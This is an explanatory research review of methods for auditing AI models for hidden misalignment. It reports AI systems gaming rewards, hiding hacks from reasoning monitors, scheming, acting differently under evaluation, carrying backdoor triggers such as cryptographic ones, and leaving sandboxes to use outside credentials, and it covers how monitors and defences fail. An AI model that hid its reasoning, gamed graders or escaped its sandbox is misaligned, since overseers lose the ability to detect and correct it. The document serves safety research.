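Many developers audit a model by reading its written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words about hacking fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

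If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, every 1,000 hacks at the start (112 of them silent) would have become 1,260 by the end (459 of them silent). Anyone who monitored only the wording would have reported a large improvement while the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. The model in that run mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

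A little optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning can help. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) added a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the reward. With light optimisation, the agents became more capable and better aligned, but with more, they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Nobody has a reliable way to predict how much optimisation is too much.

### Training models not to scheme

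A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, tried to train this behaviour away and to check whether it was gone. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that training that removes scheming and training that teaches the model to hide it look the same from the outside.

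The researchers wrote a short set of principles, the first of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read the principles and reason about them before acting. The hope was that a model with a reason to be honest would apply it in unfamiliar situations. They then measured covert actions, meaning that the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these separately from the training environments. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also reports how often each model remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated:

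| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Remarks on being tested before | Remarks on being tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

When the researchers edited remarks about being tested out of o3's reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they added such remarks, covert actions became rarer. So evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement, but the table limits how much stated awareness can explain. The trained o3 remarked on being tested in 4.5% of cases. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives at most 5.5 of 8.4 points. The calculation does not limit how much of the improvement could come from awareness that the models did not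 state.

OpenAI also ran a test based on conversations like those its users have. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of about 55%, compared with a 97% reduction in o3's covert actions in the scheming tests. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods, and it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One explanation it suggests is that the models more often recognised the scheming tests as tests.

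To test how the anti-scheming training affects an existing goal, the researchers gave a copy of o4-mini the hidden aim of sabotaging its successor, then applied the training. The training mostly suppressed the aim, but further red-teaming found cases where the model broke the principles to pursue it. The test was fairly gentle, because nobody had taught the model to resist the training. The honest behaviour survived some later training on other skills, with o4-mini's covert actions rising only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

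### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A follow-up from the same two organisations tackled the question of motive directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so more training on correct behaviour can't separate them. The researchers therefore made the two conflict:

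1. Train two copies of the model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the preferences.
2. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.
3. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise.

They used documents because a capable model that simply reads about the grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test. They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a training run that had focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

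| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. A good score on an ordinary honesty test would have shown mainly that the model expected the test to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against misbehaviour may leave the model's motive to earn reward unchanged and only update its beliefs about what each setting rewards.

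The result doesn't show that the models in the anti-scheming study were hiding anything, since these versions had never had that training. It also may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One attempt on a different model, made during a training course, can't overturn the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning need not make a model care about its grader, and that developers should therefore run the check on their own models.

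### Discard the model or train it again

Developers can discard a model that fails an audit instead of training it on what the audit found. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that discarding the model preserves far more of the audit's value than training on its findings would. For example, suppose 50 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and an audit catches 80% of the flawed ones with no false alarms. If the developers discard the 40 models it flags, 50 of the remaining 60 are sound, or 83%.

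Now suppose that they train the 40 until those pass too, and that the training removes the flaw in a share *r* of cases and hides it in the others. All 100 models pass, and the share that is sound is

$$\frac{50+40r}{100}$$

which is 90% if the training always removes the flaw and 50% if it always hides it. Retraining gives the better result only if *r* is above 5/6, the chance that a fresh model which passes the audit is sound.

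Discarding models that fail an audit works badly if sound models are rare. MacDermott considers the objection that only 1% of models might be aligned and that these might be only twice as likely to pass as the rest, and he concedes that it has force. A model that passes would then have about a 2% chance of being aligned, and even a very unreliable repair would do better. Repeating the process doesn't solve the problem. If a training method never produces a sound model, ten independent attempts still have an 89% chance of getting at least one model past an audit that catches 80% of unsound models.

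Starting again is also expensive, and developers who leave a known failure in a released model are choosing to let it happen to users. These are strong reasons to train on at least some findings. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so a developer can't keep all of them out of training. The useful decision is which measures to train on and which to hold out. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that iterating, or even training, against a detector is a useful way to study fixes, and more useful when the detector is robust. The usual reply is that developers often can't tell whether iterating is making progress or just making the detector less able to catch the failure.

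The choice of training data affects *r*. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled its own test for misbehaving agents. The test score improved, but scores on held-out audits, which weren't used to train or choose the model, did not. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training worked better with material that looked nothing like the test, including documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one comparison, about 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and improved the held-out audit score more.

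On this evidence, developers should train models on the general lesson of a failure and keep the scenarios that revealed it for testing. This is harder when the failure is narrow, such as a single jailbreak, but there is also less reason to worry that training hid the failure. A model that has learned to refuse one jailbreak has no goal that failing on the next would serve, and testing it with a new attack will show whether the training generalized.

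### A procedure for auditing after training

A developer who intends to train on audit findings can protect some of the evidence by planning for it:

1. Before training, set aside whole kinds of situation as held-out tests. A random split would put close variants of the same scenario on both sides.
2. Have one team train the model and another audit it, and don't let the training team see the held-out scenarios. OpenAI and Apollo Research divided the work roughly this way, although they shared their training and test datasets with each other.
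3. Start a fresh adversary after training and let it adapt to the new model. KataGo's retraining looked like a success until the old adversary trained further.
4. Record every use of a held-out test to choose between versions of the model. Each choice selects for passing it, even if no example from the test enters the training data.
5. Once developers train on a held-out test, count it as training data and replace it.

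The auditors then look for signs that distinguish a failure that has gone from one that has only stopped showing:

| Check after training | Sign of removal | Sign of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests unlike the training scenarios | Failures fall about as much as in training | Failures fall much less |
| Editing out the model's remarks about being tested | Behaviour stays the same | The failure returns |
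| Changing what the model believes its grader rewards | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour follows the grader |
| Comparing written reasoning with actions | Both improve | The talk stops and the actions continue |
| Adding topics or formats from the bad training data | Behaviour stays the same | The failure returns |

If a failure returns under any of these checks, training didn't remove it. Passing all five is less conclusive evidence of removal, because the model may be responding to a cue that nobody tried. The check on reasoning is also weaker for models with more control over their written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Even candid reasoning can be hard to interpret. By the end of one capabilities-focused training run, the model's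 reasoning about tests and graders was so elaborate that Apollo Research struggled to say whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

Some checks examine a model's activations or weights rather than its behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites work in which simple linear probes detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, but it leaves open whether probes would also work on deceptive models after adversarial training. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model agrees with the user's wrong answers whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on other prompts is unchanged, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to expose the behaviour, but the altered weights contain readable traces of the phrase.

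Developers can also use planted failures to estimate how often their own training removes a flaw. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight triggers, removes one at a time and measures how strongly the others still work, to see whether removing known triggers could also remove ones that nobody has found. Researchers have also proposed training an AuditBench model against one detection method, then measuring how much the hidden behaviour declines and how much worse the other methods become at finding what is left.

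## Covering inputs that no search can produce

An auditor can elicit a hidden failure only by supplying an input that triggers it. Sometimes nobody can do this before deployment, because the input is too hard to find or impossible to construct.

### Why more searching isn't enough

Christiano's argument about search times shows the difficulty even for ordinary failures. If the *N*th failure turns up after 2^*N* seconds of searching, a search that lasts *B* seconds finds about log₂ *B* failures, and doubling its length adds only one. Suppose that users then put the model through *K* times as much searching as the testers did. The number of failures they meet that the testers missed is about

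$$\log_2(KB)-\log_2 B=\log_2 K$$

The number of new failures that users meet does not depend on how long the test lasted. If *K* is a million, they meet about 20, whether the testers searched for a day or for ten years.

Most users aren't trying to break the model, so a thousand of their requests may explore less than one attempt by an adversary. But dividing *K* by 1,000 to account for this still leaves ten new failures. Assuming that each failure takes twice as much searching to find as the last isn't pessimistic, because if the difficulty grows more slowly, the extra searching finds more failures. The conclusion fails if testers can find every failure, or if training on the early failures also removes the later ones. KataGo's nine rounds of training show how hard that can be.

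### A trigger that is easy to check and infeasible to produce

Ordinary testing can't find some failures, even with an unlimited budget. A comment under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, published for a factoring contest. Anyone who had the primes could check them with a single multiplication, but finding them is far beyond any known method. An adversary could therefore read every parameter of the model, understand exactly what it does, and still be unable to write the input that makes it misbehave. If someone later publishes the factors, the deployed model will start to fail when it sees them.

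In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that this work had not broken RSA-2048 encryption, which uses many different numbers the same size as the contest number. A practical method for factoring one would probably work on the others, so the contest number was presumably still safe.

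Hubinger points out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that any condition can serve as a trigger for misbehavior if it is easier to check than to bring about. One of his examples, from 2019, was a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew then whether a proof existed. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released one found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A model built in 2019 with that trigger could have passed every test available then, and it would now misbehave when given the proof.

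These examples are contrived, but ordinary events can serve the same purpose. A model with web access could check whether thousands of unrelated websites agree about a year's worth of news. Testers would struggle to fake that agreement a year in advance.

Developers can also keep checking a model after deployment. The post on mesaoptimization discusses simulating the consequences of each action the model proposes and blocking the dangerous ones. If the factors of RSA-2048 appeared, the overseers would have them too, and could see what the model was about to do. This catches a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors. But it can miss an earlier, harmless-looking action that would disable the safeguards only if the factors later became known, because the simulation can't include factors that nobody knows yet.

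### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. Hubinger's essay develops this idea, called relaxed adversarial training, and calls the description a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge then estimates what the model would do on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be bad.

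Christiano set two conditions on the descriptions that the adversary may use:

1. It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
2. It must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist.

Broader descriptions make the second condition easier to meet and the first one harder. If the adversary could describe an input as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", it would not need to search. But no model could pass, because the failure is part of the description.

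Hubinger's solution is to weight each description by how likely it is to come true. Let α be a description and *F* the event that the model fails on an input drawn from deployment. Then

$$P(F)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha)\,P(F\mid\alpha)$$

The adversary picks a description α, the judge estimates both probabilities, and the penalty is their product. The description that assumes the failure now adds almost nothing to a safe model's penalty, because the judge estimates that it has almost no chance of coming true.

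The weighting produces small penalties that still matter. If the judge estimates that the factors appear in one input out of ten billion and that the model would fail on nine in ten of those inputs, the penalty is 9 × 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would have about 33 such failures a year.

A judge who works with probabilities can also deal with descriptions that may fit no input, without needing proof that a matching input exists. A commenter on the mesaoptimization post worried about such descriptions and considered requiring the adversary to provide that proof. But a model could misbehave only on a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly believe that such texts exist, but nobody has proved it.

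If the estimates are accurate, the penalty can't exceed the true failure probability, because it counts only failures that fit the description. But it can be much lower. If a model has ten equally likely triggers and the adversary describes one of them, the penalty is a tenth of the true probability. The adversary could avoid this by submitting "any input", which covers every failure, but then the judge would have to estimate the whole failure rate without help. Hubinger accepts that his version moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to the judge.

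The open problem is how the judge can estimate *P*(*F* | α) from the model's internals, since nobody can run the model on the input. Hubinger argues that this may be feasible because the judge only has to consider conditions that the model can detect, as no others can change its behaviour. He would also use an amplified version of the model as the judge, for example people working with the model's help, so that the judge has all the information the model has.

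The judge should be unsure about a model until it understands it, so an opaque model fails by default. This protects against a bad model that hides its workings, but a good model must also be clear enough for the judge to become confident in it. Hubinger considers this the most critical requirement, because there might be no competitive model that is transparent enough.

A judge made from the model may also share its faults. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers already trust as the judge. If it detects bad behaviour in a model 1,000 training steps later, the developers can use it to check the version halfway between the two, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. About ten checks would locate the step where the behaviour appeared, and the developers could retrain from just before it.

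A commenter objected that training against the judge's verdicts could produce a model that only appears acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this is a main concern but replied that the judge only has to work until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, the problem is ordinary overfitting, which he thinks developers can solve. That may be too optimistic, because the GPT-4o models that misbehaved only in a Python format were not deceptive, yet their failures were still hidden.

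### Changing the model's internal state

A commenter on the mesaoptimization post suggested giving the adversary some power to edit the model. If part of the model triggers bad behaviour when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary could activate that part directly, without finding the factors. Latent adversarial training is similar, but the adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, rather than its parameters.

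Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat the model as two functions. The early layers *h* turn an input into activations, and the later layers *g* turn activations into an output. The objective is the min-max one from ordinary adversarial training, except that the adversary adds a small change δ to the activations instead of the input:

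$$\min_{w}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_w(h_w(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct output for *x*ᵢ. Unlike words, activations can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient search works well on them even in a language model. Casper and colleagues hope that a model trained to withstand changes to its activations will also withstand inputs that nobody foresaw. They don't expect a real attacker to have access to the activations.

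To test this, they planted triggers in several models and then trained each model further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations. They also tested an image classifier against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. On a score combining ordinary accuracy with robustness, the latent method improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both against the unseen attacks and against triggers made of a small pasted-in patch. Its advantage was only 1.5% when the triggers were natural features of the photographs.

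The results on text were weaker. On the injury data from Redwood's experiment, the latent method's advantage was about 1%. On Llama 2, it removed triggers better than ordinary adversarial training with one training dataset and worse with another, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, all three methods strengthened the triggers, as adversarial training had in *Sleeper Agents*. Developers who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether training had removed it or strengthened it.

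The adversary in those experiments only tried to raise the loss, without aiming for any particular bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. Their adversary looks for changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to give the harmless answer anyway. They tried this on five language models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The new training used examples of harmful text but not the phrases. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The results for three of the models were:

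| Secret phrase | Before, with phrase | Ordinary training, with phrase | Latent training, with phrase | Latent training, without phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The adversary had no access to the phrases, yet the training made them far less effective. This is the best evidence that changing activations can reduce a failure whose trigger nobody knows. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. One reason to doubt this is that every model still scored lower with its phrase than without it (last two columns). The researchers also knew roughly what the harmful answers would look like, which an auditor looking for an unknown failure wouldn't. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

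Latent training also helped against jailbreaks. Compared with ordinary training to refuse, a combination that included it lowered the PAIR attack's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 14.3% to 3.3%. The combination also lowered the success rate of attacks that wrote the start of the model's answer, from 13.5% to 6.8%. The researchers could still get past the defence with a handwritten prompt that presented a question about a weapon as part of a history lesson.

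Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether latent adversarial training removes knowledge or only suppresses it. They used several unlearning methods to make a model forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained it repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this recovered most of the lost performance, 74.7% after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent adversarial training.

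Whether the adversary can flip a switch depends on where the switch is and how large a change it needs. Another commenter on the mesaoptimization post noted that a model could obscure its check for RSA-2048 so thoroughly that only an enormous change would make it act as if it had seen the factors. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger, and cryptographers have shown how to plant one in a classifier so that no observer with limited computing power can detect it.

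The opposite error is also possible, because some activations don't correspond to any real input. Training may then penalize a model for failing in a state it could never enter. The commenter who suggested editing the model worried that this could remove useful abilities, such as predicting what a hostile opponent will do.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation for each step of latent adversarial training by an average of 29.6%. They froze the model, trained only a small correction to its activations, and calculated each attack on a smaller copy of the model. Their method gave somewhat less robustness than standard latent training. On a Llama model that classified film reviews, GCG succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 2% with standard latent training and 15% with their method.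 Removing a quarter of the neurons in parts of the copy did little harm, but removing half made the attacks too unlike those on the full model to be useful for training.

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) instead reduced the training data to 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, with no harmful requests. They trained the model to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while the adversary pushed its activations towards agreement. Training took minutes on one chip. Afterwards, direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak almost never worked on Qwen3-8B, and its scores on knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same.

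A model that refuses everything would also resist jailbreaks, so Merzouk and colleagues tested models on harmless requests that sound harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, the version trained with their method refused 66%, and a version trained with standard latent training refused 99%. The 99% rate suggests that much of the standard method's apparent robustness on this model came from refusing almost anything that sounded harmful. Both 2026 papers measured resistance to attacks that researchers can already run, so they don't show whether the more efficient methods would remove an unknown trigger.

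### Proving that no permitted input causes a failure

A verifier tries to prove that every permitted input is safe. If it succeeds, its certificate covers even inputs that nobody could produce, because the proof doesn't require producing them.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2$$

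An output *s* above zero counts as safe. The ordinary input is *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and the adversary may change each by up to 0.1. The verifier carries the whole range of possible values through the network:

1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5.
2. Their sum is between 0.8 and 1.2, so *h*₁ is too. Their difference is between 0 and 0.4, so *h*₂ is too.
3. The output is at least the lowest *h*₁ minus the highest *h*₂, which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

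This proves that all of the infinitely many permitted inputs are safe. If the adversary can instead change each input by up to 0.25, the same steps give *h*₁ a minimum of 0.5 and *h*₂ a maximum of 0.7. The verifier can then prove only that the output is at least −0.2, so it issues no certificate. The network is still safe, because for positive inputs its output is always at least twice the smaller input and so can't fall below 0.3.

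The bound is too low because *h*₁ reaches its minimum when *x*₁ is 0.35 and *h*₂ reaches its maximum when *x*₁ is 0.85, and *x*₁ can't have both values at once. In effect, the verifier allows the adversary to use an impossible input, which is how Christiano describes verification in general. The most direct proof of safety would list every input with its result, but that list would be far too long. Allowing impossible attacks can make the proof much shorter, but it also means rejecting some safe models. A description that no input fits and an internal state that no input produces are both relaxations of this kind.

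In a deep network, each layer makes interval bounds looser, so they soon become useless unless developers train the network to keep them tight. Exact methods avoid this looseness by working through the combinations of neurons being on or off. A network with 300 neurons has about 10^90 combinations, though a good tool can rule out most of them in bulk. Reluplex, a tool from 2017, checked 300-neuron networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. One rule it checked was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

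Randomised smoothing works on much larger models because it only needs to run them. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability *p* above one half, no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. The system has to estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and it applies to the vote rather than to the original model.

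Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* on a classifier with about 25 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They certified correct answers on 49% of test pictures against changes of length up to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised that share to 71%, using models with hundreds of millions of parameters. But a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by only a third of one brightness level out of 255.

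Certificates for language models cover similarly narrow properties. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a way to protect a filter against strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of the versions. If the added string is within the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the method blocks the prompt whenever the filter would flag the original. The proof works for a filter of any size, but it doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without an added string.

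These certificates show that small changes to an input don't alter an answer, or that a network obeys a rule somebody can write as a formula. "Never help anyone make a nerve agent" can't be written that way. The length of a proof may soon matter less, since a computer could check the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians had a precise statement of the hypothesis from 1859, and nobody has a comparable statement of what counts as a catastrophe.

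### Would anyone know that nothing was missed?

Rohin Shah raised both problems in reply to Christiano's 2018 essay on optimising worst-case performance. Shah thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every way a model might fail, but he thought it would be very hard to make a strong argument that the adversary had missed nothing. He saw the lack of a specification as a "deal-breaker" for verification used without other methods. Tools that look inside a model would add some safety but no guarantee, because nobody could show that they reveal every failure in a form people understand.

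Christiano had already suggested three ways to work around the missing specification. Developers could train a slow, careful model of the judge and verify a fast model against it. They could start with a judge for simple questions and use each verified model to build a better judge. Or they could extend a judge of catastrophes to cover the impossible inputs that a proof allows, which would avoid the need for a formula. He considered none of these satisfactory on its own.

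Shah replied that verifying one model against another would take a lot of compute, since most methods assume that checking the specification is fast and takes essentially no compute. Christiano answered that if the judge needs somewhat more compute than the model, verification should need only somewhat more as well. Shah conceded this, but still expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model, and expected the gap to widen in more complex environments.

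Christiano wasn't convinced that Shah's expectation holds in general. Some properties are easy to satisfy, in the sense that a random model has them or that any given model is close to one that does. If the task needs nearly all of the model's capacity, adding such a property might take little extra capacity. Avoiding catastrophe could be like this, because a model that does nothing useful usually avoids it. Shah agreed that his expectation wouldn't always be true and so wasn't a clear obstruction.

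They also discussed whether a search has to cover every possible input. Christiano argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that a model trained by gradient descent gets its intelligence only from parts that do something on the training data. He imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always cooperate in tests, but only because they believe they will die otherwise. An alien who could read their thoughts would discover this without giving them a chance to escape.

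If Christiano is right, a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 may be detectable on ordinary inputs, because it repeatedly makes a check that always comes out negative. An auditor would need a way to recognise the check, but wouldn't need the factors. Christiano warned that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. It also applies less well to a trigger that someone has hidden with cryptography.

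Shah withdrew the claim that verification must take too much computation, so Christiano won that part of the argument. But Christiano didn't answer Shah's point about knowing that nothing was missed, and the later evidence mostly supports Shah. Latent adversarial training weakened triggers that its adversary had never seen, but the researchers could measure this only because they knew the trigger phrases. Certificates do establish that nothing was missed for the properties they cover, but so far those properties are much narrower than avoiding catastrophe.

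## Deciding what an audit justifies

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never cause a catastrophe. Developers therefore rely on weaker evidence when deciding whether to release a model, such as an adversary's failed attempts to make it behave dangerously. They need an argument for why that evidence is enough.

### From a test result to a safety case

In industries such as nuclear power, engineers set out this argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Suppose that a company wants a coding agent to work on its servers overnight, and that auditors have spent a month trying to make the agent steal passwords. To justify the release, the company has to argue that:

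1. The auditors never got the agent to steal a password.
2. They probably would have succeeded if the agent were prone to stealing passwords.
3. The agent will behave on the company's servers as it did in the tests.
4. Its tools, permissions and users will stay as the auditors assumed.
5. The auditors looked for all the failures that matter.
6. If the agent fails anyway, the company will notice in time to limit the harm.

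The adversarial search establishes only the first of these premises. Planted failures can support the second by showing how often the auditors' methods find a known flaw. Evaluation awareness casts doubt on the third. The rest need evidence about the company and its servers. If the last five premises are independent and the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only 77% sure that all five hold. That doesn't imply a 23% chance of disaster, because an agent can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad.

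If one attack gets the agent to steal a password, the claim that it never steals passwords is false. An audit can therefore justify blocking a release far more easily than approving one.

How much the search matters depends on the kind of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its developers' controls would stop it, and that it is trustworthy enough not to try. It adds a fourth, for very powerful systems, which relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. An adversary can test inability by fine-tuning the model to bring out hidden skills, and can test controls by acting as a hostile model trying to get past them. Neither test assumes that the model is trustworthy. Arguments from trustworthiness rely on how the model chooses to behave, so they are weakened most if it behaves differently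 when it detects signs of a test.

The company also has to say how much risk it would accept. If it waits until it has seen the results, it can always set the limit just above them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation normally sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it identifies and analyses the risks. The paper finds that emerging practice for the most advanced AI often departs from established risk management.

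### The argument behind Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a safety argument of this kind. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a second model, and its part on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
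4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatens a catastrophe, safeguards are likely to prevent it.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to do the same for unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

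The alignment tests are one of four lines of support for the third claim. The others are experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, and an examination of how these models were trained. Anthropic concludes from two of these lines that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". From all four together, it concludes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

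Combining the four lines of evidence this way makes sense only if they don't share the same errors, and two of them probably do to some extent. Earlier models have a good record partly because they passed similar tests, so if those tests miss a kind of misalignment, the company's experience and its new results could both be wrong for the same reason. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find.

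Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. In one set of tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used in general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

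In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, but complained that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes" because the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. He also agreed with Anthropic's decision on biological risk, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it, and the same question applies to misalignment.

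### What 3.1% and 96% support together

One of the clearest improvements in Mythos 5.2 came from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

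| Model | Used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The test appears to be Siren, from *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task and places something useful for it just outside the sandbox. On Siren, recent Claude models leave the sandbox roughly 20% to 33% of the time, but once outside they misbehave much less than earlier models did. If Mythos 5.2 is in that range, it used what was outside in one-eleventh to one-sixth of the cases where it got out.

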